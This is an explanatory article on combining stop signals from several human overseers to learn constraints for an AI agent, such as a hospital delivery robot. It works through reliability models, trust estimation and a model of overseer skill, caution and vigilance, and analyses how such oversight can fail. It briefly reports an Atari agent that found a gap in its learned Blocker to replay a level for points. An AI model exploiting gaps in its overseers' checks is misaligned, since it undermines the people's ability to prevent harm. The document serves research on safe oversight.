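# Combining Stop Signals from Many Different Overseers into One Learned Set of Constraints

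## Learning what an AI agent must not do from people who stop it

In learning from stops, a person watches an AI agent and halts it when its behaviour looks dangerous, and a learning program infers from the halts which situations and actions the agent should avoid. The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. It is useful because people can often recognise a dangerous act as it approaches, even when nobody could list all such acts beforehand. Learning is harder with several overseers, because some are better at spotting danger, some are more nervous, some stop paying attention, and they occasionally disagree about what is dangerous.

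An *overseer* is a person or AI monitor who watches an agent act and can interrupt it. An *intervention* is any such interruption, such as grabbing the controls, swapping one action for another or hitting a kill switch. A *stop* is the simplest kind of intervention, which halts the agent without indicating what it should have done instead.

### States, actions, reward and constraints

Suppose a robot carries medicines and blood samples around a hospital. Its *state* at any moment is its position, speed and load, together with the people and objects nearby. It chooses an *action*, such as driving on, turning or waiting, which leads, partly by chance, to a new state. It also collects *reward*, a number that its designers attach to outcomes they want, here deliveries that arrive on time. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and training is a search for the policy with the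 highest expected total reward. A *run* is one continuous stretch of activity, from the pharmacy door to the handover or to a stop.

A robot rewarded only for punctuality will take a short cut through the isolation ward if it saves forty seconds. The designers therefore need constraints, which they can write as prohibitions or as penalties. Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019), in *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, use a prohibition. They define an allowed set of states, and the run ends with no further reward as soon as the agent leaves it. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, use a penalty. Their constraint function c(s, a) is a number, zero or higher, that measures the danger of taking action a in state s. Brushing a linen trolley might score 0.1, for example, and rolling into an operating theatre 1,000. The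 agent can observe its reward but not c, so it estimates c from the stops it receives. It then looks for the policy that maximises reward minus estimated danger, added up over time with later steps counting for less. With either approach, the agent ends up with a *constraint set*, the collection of situations and actions that are forbidden or penalised.

### Trial without Error

Later work on stops often cites an experiment with Atari video games in *Trial without Error* (2017). Saunders, Sastry and colleagues wanted an agent to learn a task without causing a single catastrophe during training. Ordinary trial and error cannot achieve this, because an agent with no prior knowledge learns that an action is disastrous only by trying that action or a similar one.

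The researchers put a person between the agent and the game. At every frame, the person saw the current state and the agent's proposed action. If the person judged the action catastrophic, meaning unacceptable under any circumstances, they sent a safe action to the game instead and the agent received a penalty. The computer stored each state and proposed action, labeled by whether the person had blocked it. The researchers then trained a "Blocker", an image classifier, on these records to imitate the person's decisions. Once the Blocker did well on examples held back from training, it replaced the person.

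Nothing in an Atari game is catastrophic, so the researchers chose certain events to treat as catastrophes. In Pong, the agent was not to move its paddle near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it was not to shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, it was not to lose a life on the first level. Two of the researchers oversaw the agent for about four and a half hours at the start of training.

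With no oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With the person and then the Blocker blocking catastrophic actions, the agents in Pong and Space Invaders caused none and still learned to play well. In Road Runner the death rate fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. Agents that received large penalties but were not blocked never completely stopped committing the forbidden acts. In Pong, this seems to have happened because an agent that had stopped committing the act forgot how bad it was.

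In Road Runner, an early Blocker worked until about 16 million frames into training, when the agent discovered that it could run along the top of the screen to the corner and wait for the Coyote to kill it. This let it replay the easy first level for more points. The researchers reviewed the 20,000 frames of training data, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels and retrained the Blocker. Deaths fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. This matters for combining overseers because even two attentive researchers, watching a simple game in which they had defined the danger themselves, had made enough labelling mistakes to undo most of the protection. They could correct the labels only because they knew the right answers, and a hospital has no such answer key to check labels against.

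Human time was the other limit. Saunders and colleagues calculated it as seconds per judgement, times observations per catastrophic attempt, times the number of catastrophic examples the classifier needs. For Pong that was 0.8 × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. But an agent that already avoids most danger attempts a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations, and at that rate the same 120 examples would take 110 days. That is too long for one person, which is one practical reason for having many overseers. Another response is to automate more of the oversight. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a learned intervention agent decides when to step in, what to do and when to return control to the robot, with human takeover as a backstop.

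### How a stop differs from a label

Statisticians already have models that combine labels from unreliable annotators, inferring the true labels and each annotator's error rates together, but those labels are a different kind of data from stops. An annotator is given an item, such as an X-ray, and must say whether it shows a fracture. Any number of annotators can label the same X-ray, their answers don't change it, and a missing answer isn't evidence either way.

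An overseer stops an agent only when something seems wrong. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) builds its method on this habit. It assumes that the expert regards some region of states and actions as "good enough" and doesn't intervene while the robot stays inside it, even if the expert would have acted differently. Stops therefore cluster at the edge of what a particular overseer tolerates. In a driving simulation, the researchers varied how much the expert tolerated before stepping in. An expert who stepped in too readily kept the learner from visiting varied situations and had to do much of the driving, while one who rarely stepped in left the learner with too little to learn from.

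A stop also gives the agent little information. As Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) point out in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, a stop marks a behaviour that should not continue but doesn't show what should replace it, so an agent may avoid stops without ever doing its job. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) treats an emergency stop mathematically as a comparison between a run and a shortened version of that same run. Comparisons between any two runs, including runs with different starting points, leave strictly less ambiguity about what the person wants.

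A stop may also come later than the mistake that prompted it, because people take time to react and trouble may have been building for a while. Spencer and colleagues therefore marked the last 15 steps before each intervention as bad, which was about three metres of driving for their small robot car. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, studied when people step in by having eight participants supervise a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks. The quality of the robot's current action was almost the same when people took over as when they did not, but before a takeover the robot's progress had flattened or reversed. These participants were helping a clumsy robot finish its work, not guarding anyone from harm, so stalled progress may have little to do with safety stops. Still, if the trigger lies in the recent past, it is a mistake to blame whatever state the robot was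 in when someone pressed the button.

A stop usually ends the run. Ainsworth and colleagues picture a supervisor with a large red button and a robot crossing a cluttered room, while Poletti and colleagues send the agent back to its starting state. *Trial without Error* differs from most work on stops because its overseers replaced one action and the game went on. Overseers who take the controls give the agent even more information. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues, 2018) used a simulated drone-landing task. The person held a joystick trigger, steered the drone back on course and let go, which gave the agent an example of how to recover. A stop gives no such example, and nobody learns whether the hospital robot would have braked by itself. Statisticians call this kind of loss censoring.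 It is worse with several overseers on one run, because the first stop also prevents anyone from seeing what the others would have done a second later.

Most of the time, overseers don't stop the agent. *Silence* is a moment at which an overseer could have stopped the agent and did not, and researchers usually treat it as approval. Poletti and colleagues call it "safe-feedback", and Spencer and colleagues count it as good enough. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) offers some evidence for this reading. In that study, 26 volunteers judged the moves of a Pac-Man player with one button for good moves and one for bad, and were silent 30% of the time on average. Agents learned better when the program took silence to mean "good" than when it took silence to mean "bad", even with volunteers who had been told that silence would count as bad. But the clips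 showed fairly sensible play, so calling every move good also worked better than calling every move bad. Cederborg and colleagues suspect that silence means different things from different teachers.

A stop button provides less information than their two buttons did, because an overseer can't press "good" to show that they are paying attention. Even explicit approval doesn't always show that someone has considered the action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for harmless commands, but the company also takes the figure as a sign that manual review can become habit. Since people can approve actions out of habit, not pressing stop is even weaker evidence that an overseer found an action acceptable.

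### Four overseers and a delivery robot

People oversee agents in very different ways. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) sorts 400 recorded sessions with web-browsing agents into four patterns, from hands-off supervision to full takeover by the user. Oversight also changes with experience. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, which reports on an Anthropic study, experienced users let the agent work for long periods without approving each step, yet interrupt more often when something seems unusual. The same period without an interruption therefore means something different for an experienced user than for a beginner.

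Suppose the hospital robot has four overseers who watch it through its cameras, and each has a stop button. One or more of them are on duty during each run. If anyone presses a button, the robot halts and the run ends. A log records the robot's path, the time of the stop, who was on duty and who pressed.

Ada is good at telling dangerous behaviour from safe behaviour, and she is neither too quick nor too slow to stop the robot. Ben sees everything Ada sees just as clearly, but he stops the robot at much less apparent danger, such as a child at the far end of a corridor. Cleo's judgement is as good as Ada's when she is watching the screen, but she often isn't. Dev is as skilled and attentive as Ada but, unlike the other three, considers it dangerous for the robot to pass close to a patient's bed. All four know that the robot sometimes wakes or frightens a patient, but Dev considers this a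 harm that the hospital shouldn't cause to save a minute, while the others consider it a nuisance.

The robot passes half a metre from an occupied bed with all four on duty, and Dev stops it. On another run it approaches a junction at a moderate speed, and Ben stops it well before Ada would have. On a third it heads for a wet floor while Cleo is on the phone, and Ada stops it. Each time, the log records that one person pressed stop and the other three didn't. A program that goes by the majority would treat all three stops as false alarms, including Ada's, even though she was simply the first to press.

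How much weight a learning program should give to overseers who err depends partly on the kind of error, because some errors do more harm than others. For needless stops, Ainsworth and colleagues prove an upper limit on the reward lost. If each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, forbidding states that a competent policy would have used loses at most the length of the run times the summed chances of visiting those states. For example, if a robot is forbidden to use one doorway that a good route uses in one run out of twenty, and each run lasts 200 steps, it loses at most 10 points out of a possible 200. This limit covers only lost deliveries, since the robot's reward does not include the harm from a danger that everyone missed. Inconsistent overseers can also hold back learning. When Spencer and colleagues trained a simulated racing car under an expert that scored similar-looking situations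 very differently, the car's performance levelled off early and more training did not help. They worked with one expert at a time and left differences between several experts to future research.

The other question is what to do when the overseers disagree about what is dangerous. Dev and the other three dispute whether the robot may pass half a metre from a sleeping patient. Better estimates of their skill or attention will not resolve this, because errors can only be measured against a right answer, and they disagree about what the right answer is.

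## How label-aggregation models estimate who is reliable

A *reliability model* is a statistical model that combines labels from unreliable annotators. Its task looks circular because measuring someone's errors requires the right answers, and the annotators' labels are the only source of those answers. This problem arose in medicine before machine learning, since observers record the same fact about a patient differently and often nobody can look up the truth. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing the right answers, and most later methods build on it.

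Suppose the hospital shows Ada, Ben and Cleo six recorded clips of the delivery robot. Each clip plays to the end, and all three mark it "dangerous" or "safe", as in ordinary labelling.

### A hidden label and two error rates

In the Dawid-Skene model, each clip has a true label that nobody sees, and a fraction p of all clips are dangerous. Each annotator has a *confusion matrix*, a table that gives the chance of each answer for each true label. With two labels, two numbers determine the whole table. The *hit rate* h is the chance that the annotator calls a dangerous clip dangerous, and the *false-alarm rate* f is the chance that they call a safe clip dangerous.

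The model also assumes that annotators err independently once the true label is fixed. If a clip is dangerous and Ada misses it, Cleo is no more likely to miss it too. This makes the arithmetic easy, because the chances of independent events multiply. Suppose Ada and Ben call a clip dangerous and Cleo calls it safe. The chance of those three answers is h(Ada) × h(Ben) × (1 − h(Cleo)) if the clip is dangerous, and f(Ada) × f(Ben) × (1 − f(Cleo)) if it is safe. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that the clip is dangerous:

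odds = p/(1 − p) × h(Ada)/f(Ada) × h(Ben)/f(Ben) × (1 − h(Cleo))/(1 − f(Cleo))

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Each "dangerous" answer adds log(h/f), and each "safe" answer adds log((1 − h)/(1 − f)), which is negative for anyone better than chance. So the best estimate of the true label is a vote in which each answer has its own weight. This reduces to a simple majority vote when everyone is equally accurate and dangerous clips are as common as safe ones.

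### One round of expectation-maximisation by hand

Nobody knows h, f or p in advance, so Dawid and Skene estimated them by *expectation-maximisation* (EM). EM alternates between estimating the error rates from the current guesses about the labels and updating those guesses using the error rates. The first guess for each clip can be the share of annotators who called it dangerous.

| Clip | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Starting guess | After one round |
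|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dangerous | dangerous | dangerous | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 2 | dangerous | dangerous | safe | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 3 | dangerous | safe | dangerous | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 4 | safe | dangerous | safe | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 5 | safe | dangerous | safe | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 6 | safe | safe | safe | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The starting guesses add up to 3, so the expected number of dangerous clips is 3 out of 6, and p is 0.5. Ada called clips 1, 2 and 3 dangerous. Their guesses add up to 1 + 0.67 + 0.67 = 2.33, so her hit rate is 2.33/3, or 0.78. The same three clips contribute 0 + 0.33 + 0.33 = 0.67 to the expected number of safe clips, which is also 3, so her false-alarm rate is 0.22. The same sums for Ben and Cleo, with natural logarithms for the weights, give:

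| Annotator | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Weight of "dangerous" | Weight of "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.78 | 0.22 | +1.25 | −1.25 |
| Ben | 0.78 | 0.56 | +0.34 | −0.69 |
| Cleo | 0.56 | 0.11 | +1.61 | −0.69 |

These weights then update the guesses. For clip 2 the total is 1.25 + 0.34 − 0.69 = 0.90, or odds of 2.45 to 1 and a probability of 0.71. For clip 3 it is 1.25 − 0.69 + 1.61 = 2.17, or odds of 8.75 to 1 and a probability of 0.90. A majority vote would treat the two clips alike, since each had two votes for "dangerous" and one for "safe". Clip 3 gets the higher probability here because Cleo, who seldom votes "dangerous", did so on that clip. Ben's "dangerous" vote on clip 2 adds little because he calls most things dangerous.

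Further rounds repeat the two steps with the new probabilities. No round makes the observed answers less likely under the model, but this doesn't guarantee that the estimates get closer to the truth. The probability that clip 2 is dangerous falls below one half after about a dozen rounds on this table. The calculation eventually settles on a solution in which Cleo never errs and both Ada and Ben were wrong about clip 2. That solution fits the 18 answers slightly better than one in which Ada never errs, but six clips are too few to determine which is right.

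Large data sets have the same problem with annotators who contribute few labels. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applied Dawid-Skene to 10,461 comparisons between language-model answers, labelled by 227 people. The average reliability was 0.646 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a few annotators scored below 0.4. Most of these low scores came from people who had labelled very few comparisons.

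With enough labels, the method usually beats majority voting. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) reports results on three data sets labelled by paid online workers. Dawid-Skene cut the error rate from 21.3% to 12.0% on 108 items with 39 annotators, from 10.3% to 7.3% on 800 items with 164 annotators, and from 34.9% to 30.0% on 19,033 items with 762 annotators. When individual labels are very poor, as in the last data set, good weighting recovers only some of the lost accuracy. EM can also get stuck on a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so a good starting guess helps.

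### What makes the error rates recoverable

A simplified version of the model, which statisticians call the *one-coin model*, shows why agreement alone can reveal who is right. It assumes that each annotator is as accurate on dangerous clips as on safe ones. For example, among three such annotators, X and Y agree on 74% of clips, X and Z on 66%, and Y and Z on 62%. If each agreement counts as +1 and each disagreement as −1, the averages for the three pairs are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24.

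An annotator with accuracy q has a *signal* of 2q − 1, which is 1 for someone who is always right, 0 for someone who guesses at random and −1 for someone who is always wrong. Because errors are independent, each pair's average score is the product of their two signals. Multiplying the two averages that involve X and dividing by the third cancels out Y and Z and leaves the square of X's signal: 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. X's signal is therefore 0.8, so X is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for Y and 70% for Z, without using any known correct answers.

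The full model needs three annotators too. With two possible labels, three annotators can produce eight patterns of answers, and the frequencies of those patterns give seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: three hit rates, three false-alarm rates and p. With two annotators, there are only three numbers for five unknowns, so many different sets of error rates would fit equally well. Ibrahim and colleagues explain that three annotators are enough if they label enough of the same items and each one's answers depend at least a little on the truth.

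Even then, one ambiguity remains, because the square root of 0.64 is 0.8 or −0.8. The same agreement rates also fit if X is right 10% of the time, Y 20% and Z 30%. In the full model, swapping "dangerous" and "safe" throughout, and reversing everyone's error rates to match, leaves the probability of every observed answer unchanged. More labels can't resolve this, so the analyst has to bring in outside knowledge, usually the assumption that most annotators do better than chance. This is plausible for overseers with a stop button, since their job is to recognize danger.

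### Features, difficulty and sequence

Dawid and Skene's model uses only the labels, not the content of the clips. Since 2010, researchers have also trained a classifier on the items' features while estimating the annotators' error rates, using each to inform the other. For the hospital robot, the features might be its speed and its distance from the nearest person. The classifier can then estimate the correct label for a clip that nobody has labelled, which an agent needs because it never meets exactly the same situation twice.

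The original Dawid-Skene model also treats all items with the same true label as equally hard. GLAD (generative model of labels, abilities and difficulties) drops this assumption. In GLAD, the chance of a correct answer depends on the annotator's ability multiplied by how easy the item is, so even an expert does little better than guess on a very hard item. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) argues that the Dawid-Skene model fails to match the distribution of real ratings, and that this biases any system trained on its output. The paper's model adds each item's difficulty, how sharply the item separates good annotators from bad ones, and how easy it is to guess. Without such terms, an overseer who works the crowded night shift in an emergency department will look worse than an equally able colleague who watches an empty corridor.

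A robot's run is a sequence, like text in which annotators mark stretches of words. An annotator who has just marked a word as part of a name will probably treat the next word differently from one who hasn't. In *A Bayesian Approach for Sequence Tagging with Crowds*, Simpson and Gurevych (2018) gave each annotator a confusion matrix that depends on their own previous label as well as on the truth, and combined it with a model of how true labels follow one another. They also gave the error rates a prior, a starting belief that annotators are somewhat better than chance. This prevents the labels from being swapped and steadies the estimates for annotators who have labeled little.

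They tested the method on names in news text, descriptions of patients in medical abstracts, and arguments for or against a topic. They measured performance by F1, which balances missed stretches against false ones and has a maximum of 100. On the three tasks, in that order, majority voting scored 65.4, 64.3 and 34.8; Dawid-Skene scored 74.4, 68.7 and 47.4; and the sequence model scored 77.4, 72.8 and 60.1. The gain was largest for arguments, which are about 17 words long, while names are usually one or two. A period of danger in a robot's run also lasts many frames, so the argument task is probably the closest of the three to oversight, although the annotators labelled every word, including the uninteresting ones.

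### Trainers who judge an agent's actions

Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021) applied the idea to agents in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*. They started from Advise, an earlier algorithm in which one trainer watches an agent and marks some of its actions "right" or "wrong". Advise has a single measure of reliability, the *consistency* C, which is the chance that a given mark is correct. The designer has to supply C in advance.

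For each action in each state, the program keeps a running count Δ, the number of "right" marks minus the number of "wrong" ones. The trainer's marks then give each action a weight:

weight of action a = C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions)

Suppose a robot at a junction can brake or drive on, and a trainer with C = 0.8 has marked braking right three times and wrong once. Braking has Δ = 2 and driving on has Δ = 0. The weights are 0.8² = 0.64 for braking and 0.2² = 0.04 for driving on, a ratio of 16 to 1 in favour of braking. The robot multiplies these weights by the probabilities its own experience suggests, and uses the results to choose an action.

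When there are several trainers, Yamagata and colleagues multiply the trainers' weights together, using a separate C for each trainer, which is the one-coin model again. If there are two possible actions, each net "right" mark from a trainer adds log(C/(1 − C)) to the log-odds that the action is best.

They estimate C by EM, one trainer at a time. The hidden label is whether an action is the best one in its state. Starting from C = 0.5, the program calculates the probability P₁ that the action is best, using both the trainer's marks and what the agent has learned from rewards. It then updates C to the expected share of correct marks:

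C = (P₁ × number of "right" marks + (1 − P₁) × number of "wrong" marks) / total marks

If P₁ is 0.9 for braking at the junction, three "right" marks and one "wrong" give C = (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1)/4 = 0.70. The program repeats the two steps until C stops changing. The result is an estimate for one state and action, which the program adds to a running average for the trainer as the agent moves around. Estimates based on more marks and larger learned values shift the average further. Older evidence loses 2% of its weight at each update, so the average can follow changes in the trainer's reliability.

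The researchers tested this with Pac-Man, a game Cederborg and colleagues had also used in their study of silence, on a five-by-five grid. Clearing the board earned 500 points, eating a pellet earned 10, meeting a ghost lost 500, and each step lost 1. An agent that had already mastered the game supplied the right answers, and eight simulated trainers each passed them on correctly with a fixed probability C, with values spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.9. The feedback frequency was set to 0.2. Over 200 repetitions of 2,000 games each, the estimates of C for all eight trainers converged on the true values. The agent using these estimates learned faster than either an agent with no trainers or one that assumed C = 0.8 for every trainer.

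This success depended on an outside check that learning from stops lacks. Yamagata and colleagues compared each trainer with the agent's own experience of reward rather than with other trainers, so they could estimate the reliability of even a single trainer. The hospital robot's reward leaves out danger, so if Ada keeps marking the short cut through the isolation ward as wrong while the reward keeps favouring it, this method will lower her C. The researchers do suggest that a low estimate should prompt managers to check the reward function as well as the trainer. For safety feedback, it would be more natural to suspect a fault in the reward function.

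*MTIRL* (Guo, Norman and Gerding, 2022) describes a system for agents that have no useful reward to check against. The system estimates each trainer's trustworthiness from α, the accumulated evidence that they are right, and β, the evidence that they are wrong. With a neutral starting point, the estimate is (α + 1)/(α + β + 2), so a new trainer begins at 0.5. After each question, the system adds to α for trainers who agreed with the combined answer and to β for those who did not. It adds more when the combined answer is more certain.

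Early on, these estimates are little better than guesses, and multiplying probabilities makes a wrong guess count heavily. The program therefore starts close to an ordinary weighted vote and moves towards the Bayesian product as evidence accumulates. Guo and colleagues tested this on 1,000 yes-or-no questions with 50 simulated trainers, each of whom answered a tenth of the questions. They varied the trainers' average accuracy from 51% to 100% and how much the trainers differed. The mixed method was nearly always the most accurate. Simple voting did slightly better only when all trainers were equally good and less than 75% accurate, because there were then no differences in reliability to learn. The mixed method's advantage was often small, and 487 of 900 comparisons with other methods were statistically significant.

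They also had five simulated trainers guide an agent across a ten-by-ten grid with cliffs. The program stored earlier answers and asked again about the uncertain ones. With trainers who were right 70% of the time on average, the agent came about 90% of the way to the best solution, compared with about 70% with a single trainer. Asking for new answers at every step took around ten times as much feedback and did not improve the result. An overseer of a real robot can't give a second opinion as easily, because the moment in question has passed, although a recording might work.

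*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) examines how best to use limited human attention. It replaces the single estimate of each trainer's C with a probability distribution, which shows how uncertain the estimate is. After each episode, the agent asks for feedback on the actions it is least sure about. The four simulated trainers had C values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3.

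The most realistic test was insulin dosing for virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. During training, the agent kept a virtual child's blood glucose in the healthy range 36.7% of the time without feedback, 49.5% with feedback on randomly chosen actions, and 54.4% with feedback on uncertain ones. For a virtual adult, the figures were 60.6%, 80.4% and 88.6%. Most of the gain came from having any feedback at all, and choosing which actions to ask about added a smaller amount. In a simple taxi game with many good routes, that choice made almost no difference. With stops, the agent can't make that choice, because the overseers decide when to press the button.

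### Why a trainer who is usually wrong is useful

Yamagata and colleagues also ran their Pac-Man agent with one trainer at a time. A trainer with C = 0.2 helped almost exactly as much as one with C = 0.8, and trainers near 0.5 helped least. This follows from the log-odds weighting. A "right" mark from the trainer with C = 0.8 adds log(0.8/0.2) = +1.39 to the case for an action, while the same mark from the trainer with C = 0.2 adds log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. The program in effect reverses the second trainer's feedback, which is then correct 80% of the time. With C = 0.5 the weight is log(1) = 0, so the feedback has no effect.

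A trainer who is always wrong reveals the right answer only when there are two possible answers. If there are four doors, the listener can rule out the one the trainer picks but still has three left. The agent must also know that the trainer is usually wrong. When the researchers fixed C, the trainer's assumed reliability, at 0.8 regardless of the real value, performance suffered badly because the agent confidently followed bad advice.

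Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, studied how a program can find out whose feedback to reverse when it has no reward to check against. Their experts compare two runs and say which is better. The program learns a reward R for runs and a trust value α for each expert, and the chance that an expert prefers run 1 to run 2 is

σ(α × (R(run 1) − R(run 2)))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Positive trust means that the expert tends to prefer the better run. Trust near zero means that their choices are close to random, and with negative trust the program reverses them. Because a stop can count as a comparison between a run and a shortened version of it, this model could in principle accept stops as well.

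Here, swapping the labels means reversing the signs of both the reward and the trust placed in each overseer. This leaves all the predictions unchanged, but an agent with a reversed reward will pursue exactly what it should avoid. Hosseini and colleagues deal with this by starting the reward at zero and trusting all overseers equally. The first updates then follow the majority, and later ones reinforce that choice.

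In simulations with three reliable experts and one perverse expert, who always favoured the worse run, the program chose the correct direction in all 200 trials. With one reliable expert and three perverse ones, it chose the wrong direction in all 200. When it started from large random rewards instead, it was right in only 36% of trials with the reliable majority. The researchers then tried every mixture of reliable, random and perverse experts in a group of ten, and the program was right about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered perverse ones. So the method still relies on majority rule, but applies it once, to the direction of the whole reward, while ordinary voting applies it to every case.

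The gains for simulated robots were large. In a task that required sweeping an object into a hole, with three reliable experts and one perverse one, the agent succeeded about 85% of the time. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 100% of the time, and one that trusted all four experts equally stayed near zero. On a walking task with two reliable experts, two random ones and one perverse one, the agent reached a score of about 950. A version that used Dawid-Skene error rates instead of signed trust levelled off at about 850 and later dropped to around 700. When feedback was scarce, replacing a random expert with a perverse one raised the score in most of the matched cases, in one from 263 to 533.

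Perverse experts like these are convenient for a simulation because they are always wrong in the same way. When Hosseini and colleagues had an expert reverse only some of its answers, trust settled near zero or slightly above it, and the program mostly ignored that expert. Real overseers who err are much more likely to be wrong only some of the time. Reversing stop signals is also dangerous, because it would make the robot more willing to do something after a person had halted it. If the estimate of that person were wrong, the robot would treat a sound warning as permission. A cautious designer could keep trust from falling below zero, which would give up some information from saboteurs but lose little if there were none.

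### The assumptions that stops break

All these methods assume that each question has one true answer. Huang and colleagues state this explicitly for preferences between language-model answers, and add that the hidden "true preference" is a statistical device, not a claim that one answer is objectively correct. The assumption is reasonable for a wet floor but not for the bedside, where a reliability model would count Dev's stops as false alarms and lower its estimate of his reliability everywhere else too.

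The clip experiment also had everyone's answers. The Dawid-Skene model can handle missing ones. The Stan User's Guide, the manual for a statistical programming language, explains that the calculation simply leaves them out of the product. This is harmless when an answer is missing for a reason unrelated to the danger, such as Ben's day off. But when Ada stops the robot at the wet floor, the others' answers are missing because the floor was dangerous and Ada was quick.

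These models also need each overseer's reliability to stay constant, or at least change slowly. A hit rate of 0.56 fits an overseer who always notices 56% of dangers. It also fits one who notices 80% of them when she is watching the screen, but watches only 70% of the time, and whose silence means nothing while she is on the phone. Yamagata and colleagues' C is a single number, so it can't separate caution from lack of skill, and Ben would look like a poor judge. They suggest estimating C separately for different groups of states. This would help with a trainer who is unreliable only in certain situations, but an overseer's attention depends on more than where the robot is.

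The hardest assumption to defend is that annotators make errors independently. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that annotators with similar training may make similar mistakes, and describe methods that first sort annotators into groups and then count each group's shared judgement once. In simulations with 80 annotators in four groups, these methods did better than ones that ignored the groups. Simpson and Gurevych accept that independence is a strong assumption but argue that breaking it seldom changes which label comes out as most probable. That may be good enough for tagging text, but a robot deciding whether to proceed also needs to know how probable danger is, and that estimate can be badly wrong. If four overseers with Ada's estimated error rates all stay silent, a model that assumes independence and starts from even odds would put the odds that the robot's behaviour is safe at 150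 to 1. But their silence is no evidence of safety if all four are watching through the same camera and a linen trolley is blocking the view.

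## Skill, caution and vigilance as separate traits of an overseer

A single accuracy score, like Yamagata and colleagues' C, isn't enough to distinguish Ben's caution from Cleo's inattention. If half of the situations the robot meets are dangerous, Ada makes the right call 84% of the time, Ben 74% and Cleo 70%, using error rates worked out below. Ben and Cleo look similarly mediocre. If only one situation in a hundred is dangerous, which is closer to conditions in a hospital corridor, Ada scores 84%, Ben 50% and Cleo 90%. Cleo now scores highest of the three because she rarely intervenes and intervention is rarely needed, and an overseer who never intervened would score 99%.

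Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for experiments on the limits of the senses, replaces the single score with two. It assumes that every situation gives the observer some evidence of danger. Dangerous situations give more on average than safe ones, but the amounts vary and the two ranges overlap. The observer responds when the evidence passes a cut-off, called the *criterion*. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the difference between the average evidence from dangerous situations and from safe ones, measured in units of their spread. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) explains that a fall in the hit rate alone doesn't show which of the two has changed. Lower sensitivity also raises the false-alarm rate, while a stricter criterion lowers it.

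### A model with three traits

An overseer with a stop button may also not be watching at all, so the model needs a third trait:

P(stop | x) = v · Φ(k(x − τ))

Here x is how dangerous the situation looks. *Skill*, k, is how well the overseer tells dangerous behaviour from safe behaviour. The threshold τ is how much apparent danger the overseer needs to see before pressing, so a low τ means high *caution*. *Vigilance*, v, is the chance that the overseer is attentive. Φ is the normal distribution function, so Φ(z) is the chance that a random draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. Φ(0) is 0.50, Φ(1) is 0.84 and Φ(2) is 0.98.

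The formula assumes that an overseer watching a screen perceives x plus normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation 1/k, so a more skilled overseer has less noise. The overseer presses if the result exceeds τ, which happens when the noise exceeds τ − x, with probability Φ(k(x − τ)). The overseer can press only while watching, so the formula multiplies this probability by v.

Let x be +1 for a dangerous situation and −1 for a safe one, and give all three overseers the same skill, k = 1. Ada has τ = 0 and v = 1, so she stops Φ(1) = 0.84 of dangerous situations and Φ(−1) = 0.16 of safe ones. Ben also watches all the time, but he has τ = −1, so he stops Φ(2) = 0.98 of dangerous situations and Φ(0) = 0.50 of safe ones. Cleo has Ada's threshold but v = 0.6, so her rates are 0.6 times Ada's, or 0.50 and 0.10.

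### How much a stop or a silence tells the robot

A stop multiplies the odds of danger by (hit rate)/(false-alarm rate), and silence multiplies them by (1 − hit rate)/(1 − false-alarm rate), as with labels in the Dawid-Skene model. The last two columns of the table assume a prior 10% chance of danger.

| Overseer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | A stop multiplies the odds by | Silence multiplies the odds by | Chance of danger after a stop | Chance of danger after silence |
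|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.84 | 0.16 | 5.3 | 0.19 | 37% | 2.1% |
| Ben | 0.98 | 0.50 | 1.95 | 0.05 | 18% | 0.5% |
| Cleo | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5.3 | 0.55 | 37% | 5.7% |

A stop from Cleo is just as strong evidence of harm as a stop from Ada. Cleo's vigilance v multiplies both her hit rate and her false-alarm rate, so it cancels in their ratio. She only presses stop when she is watching, and when she watches she is as good as Ada. Her silence is weak evidence of safety because she may have been on the phone. Ben stops half of all harmless situations, so a stop from him is weak evidence of harm, but a situation he lets pass is very probably safe.

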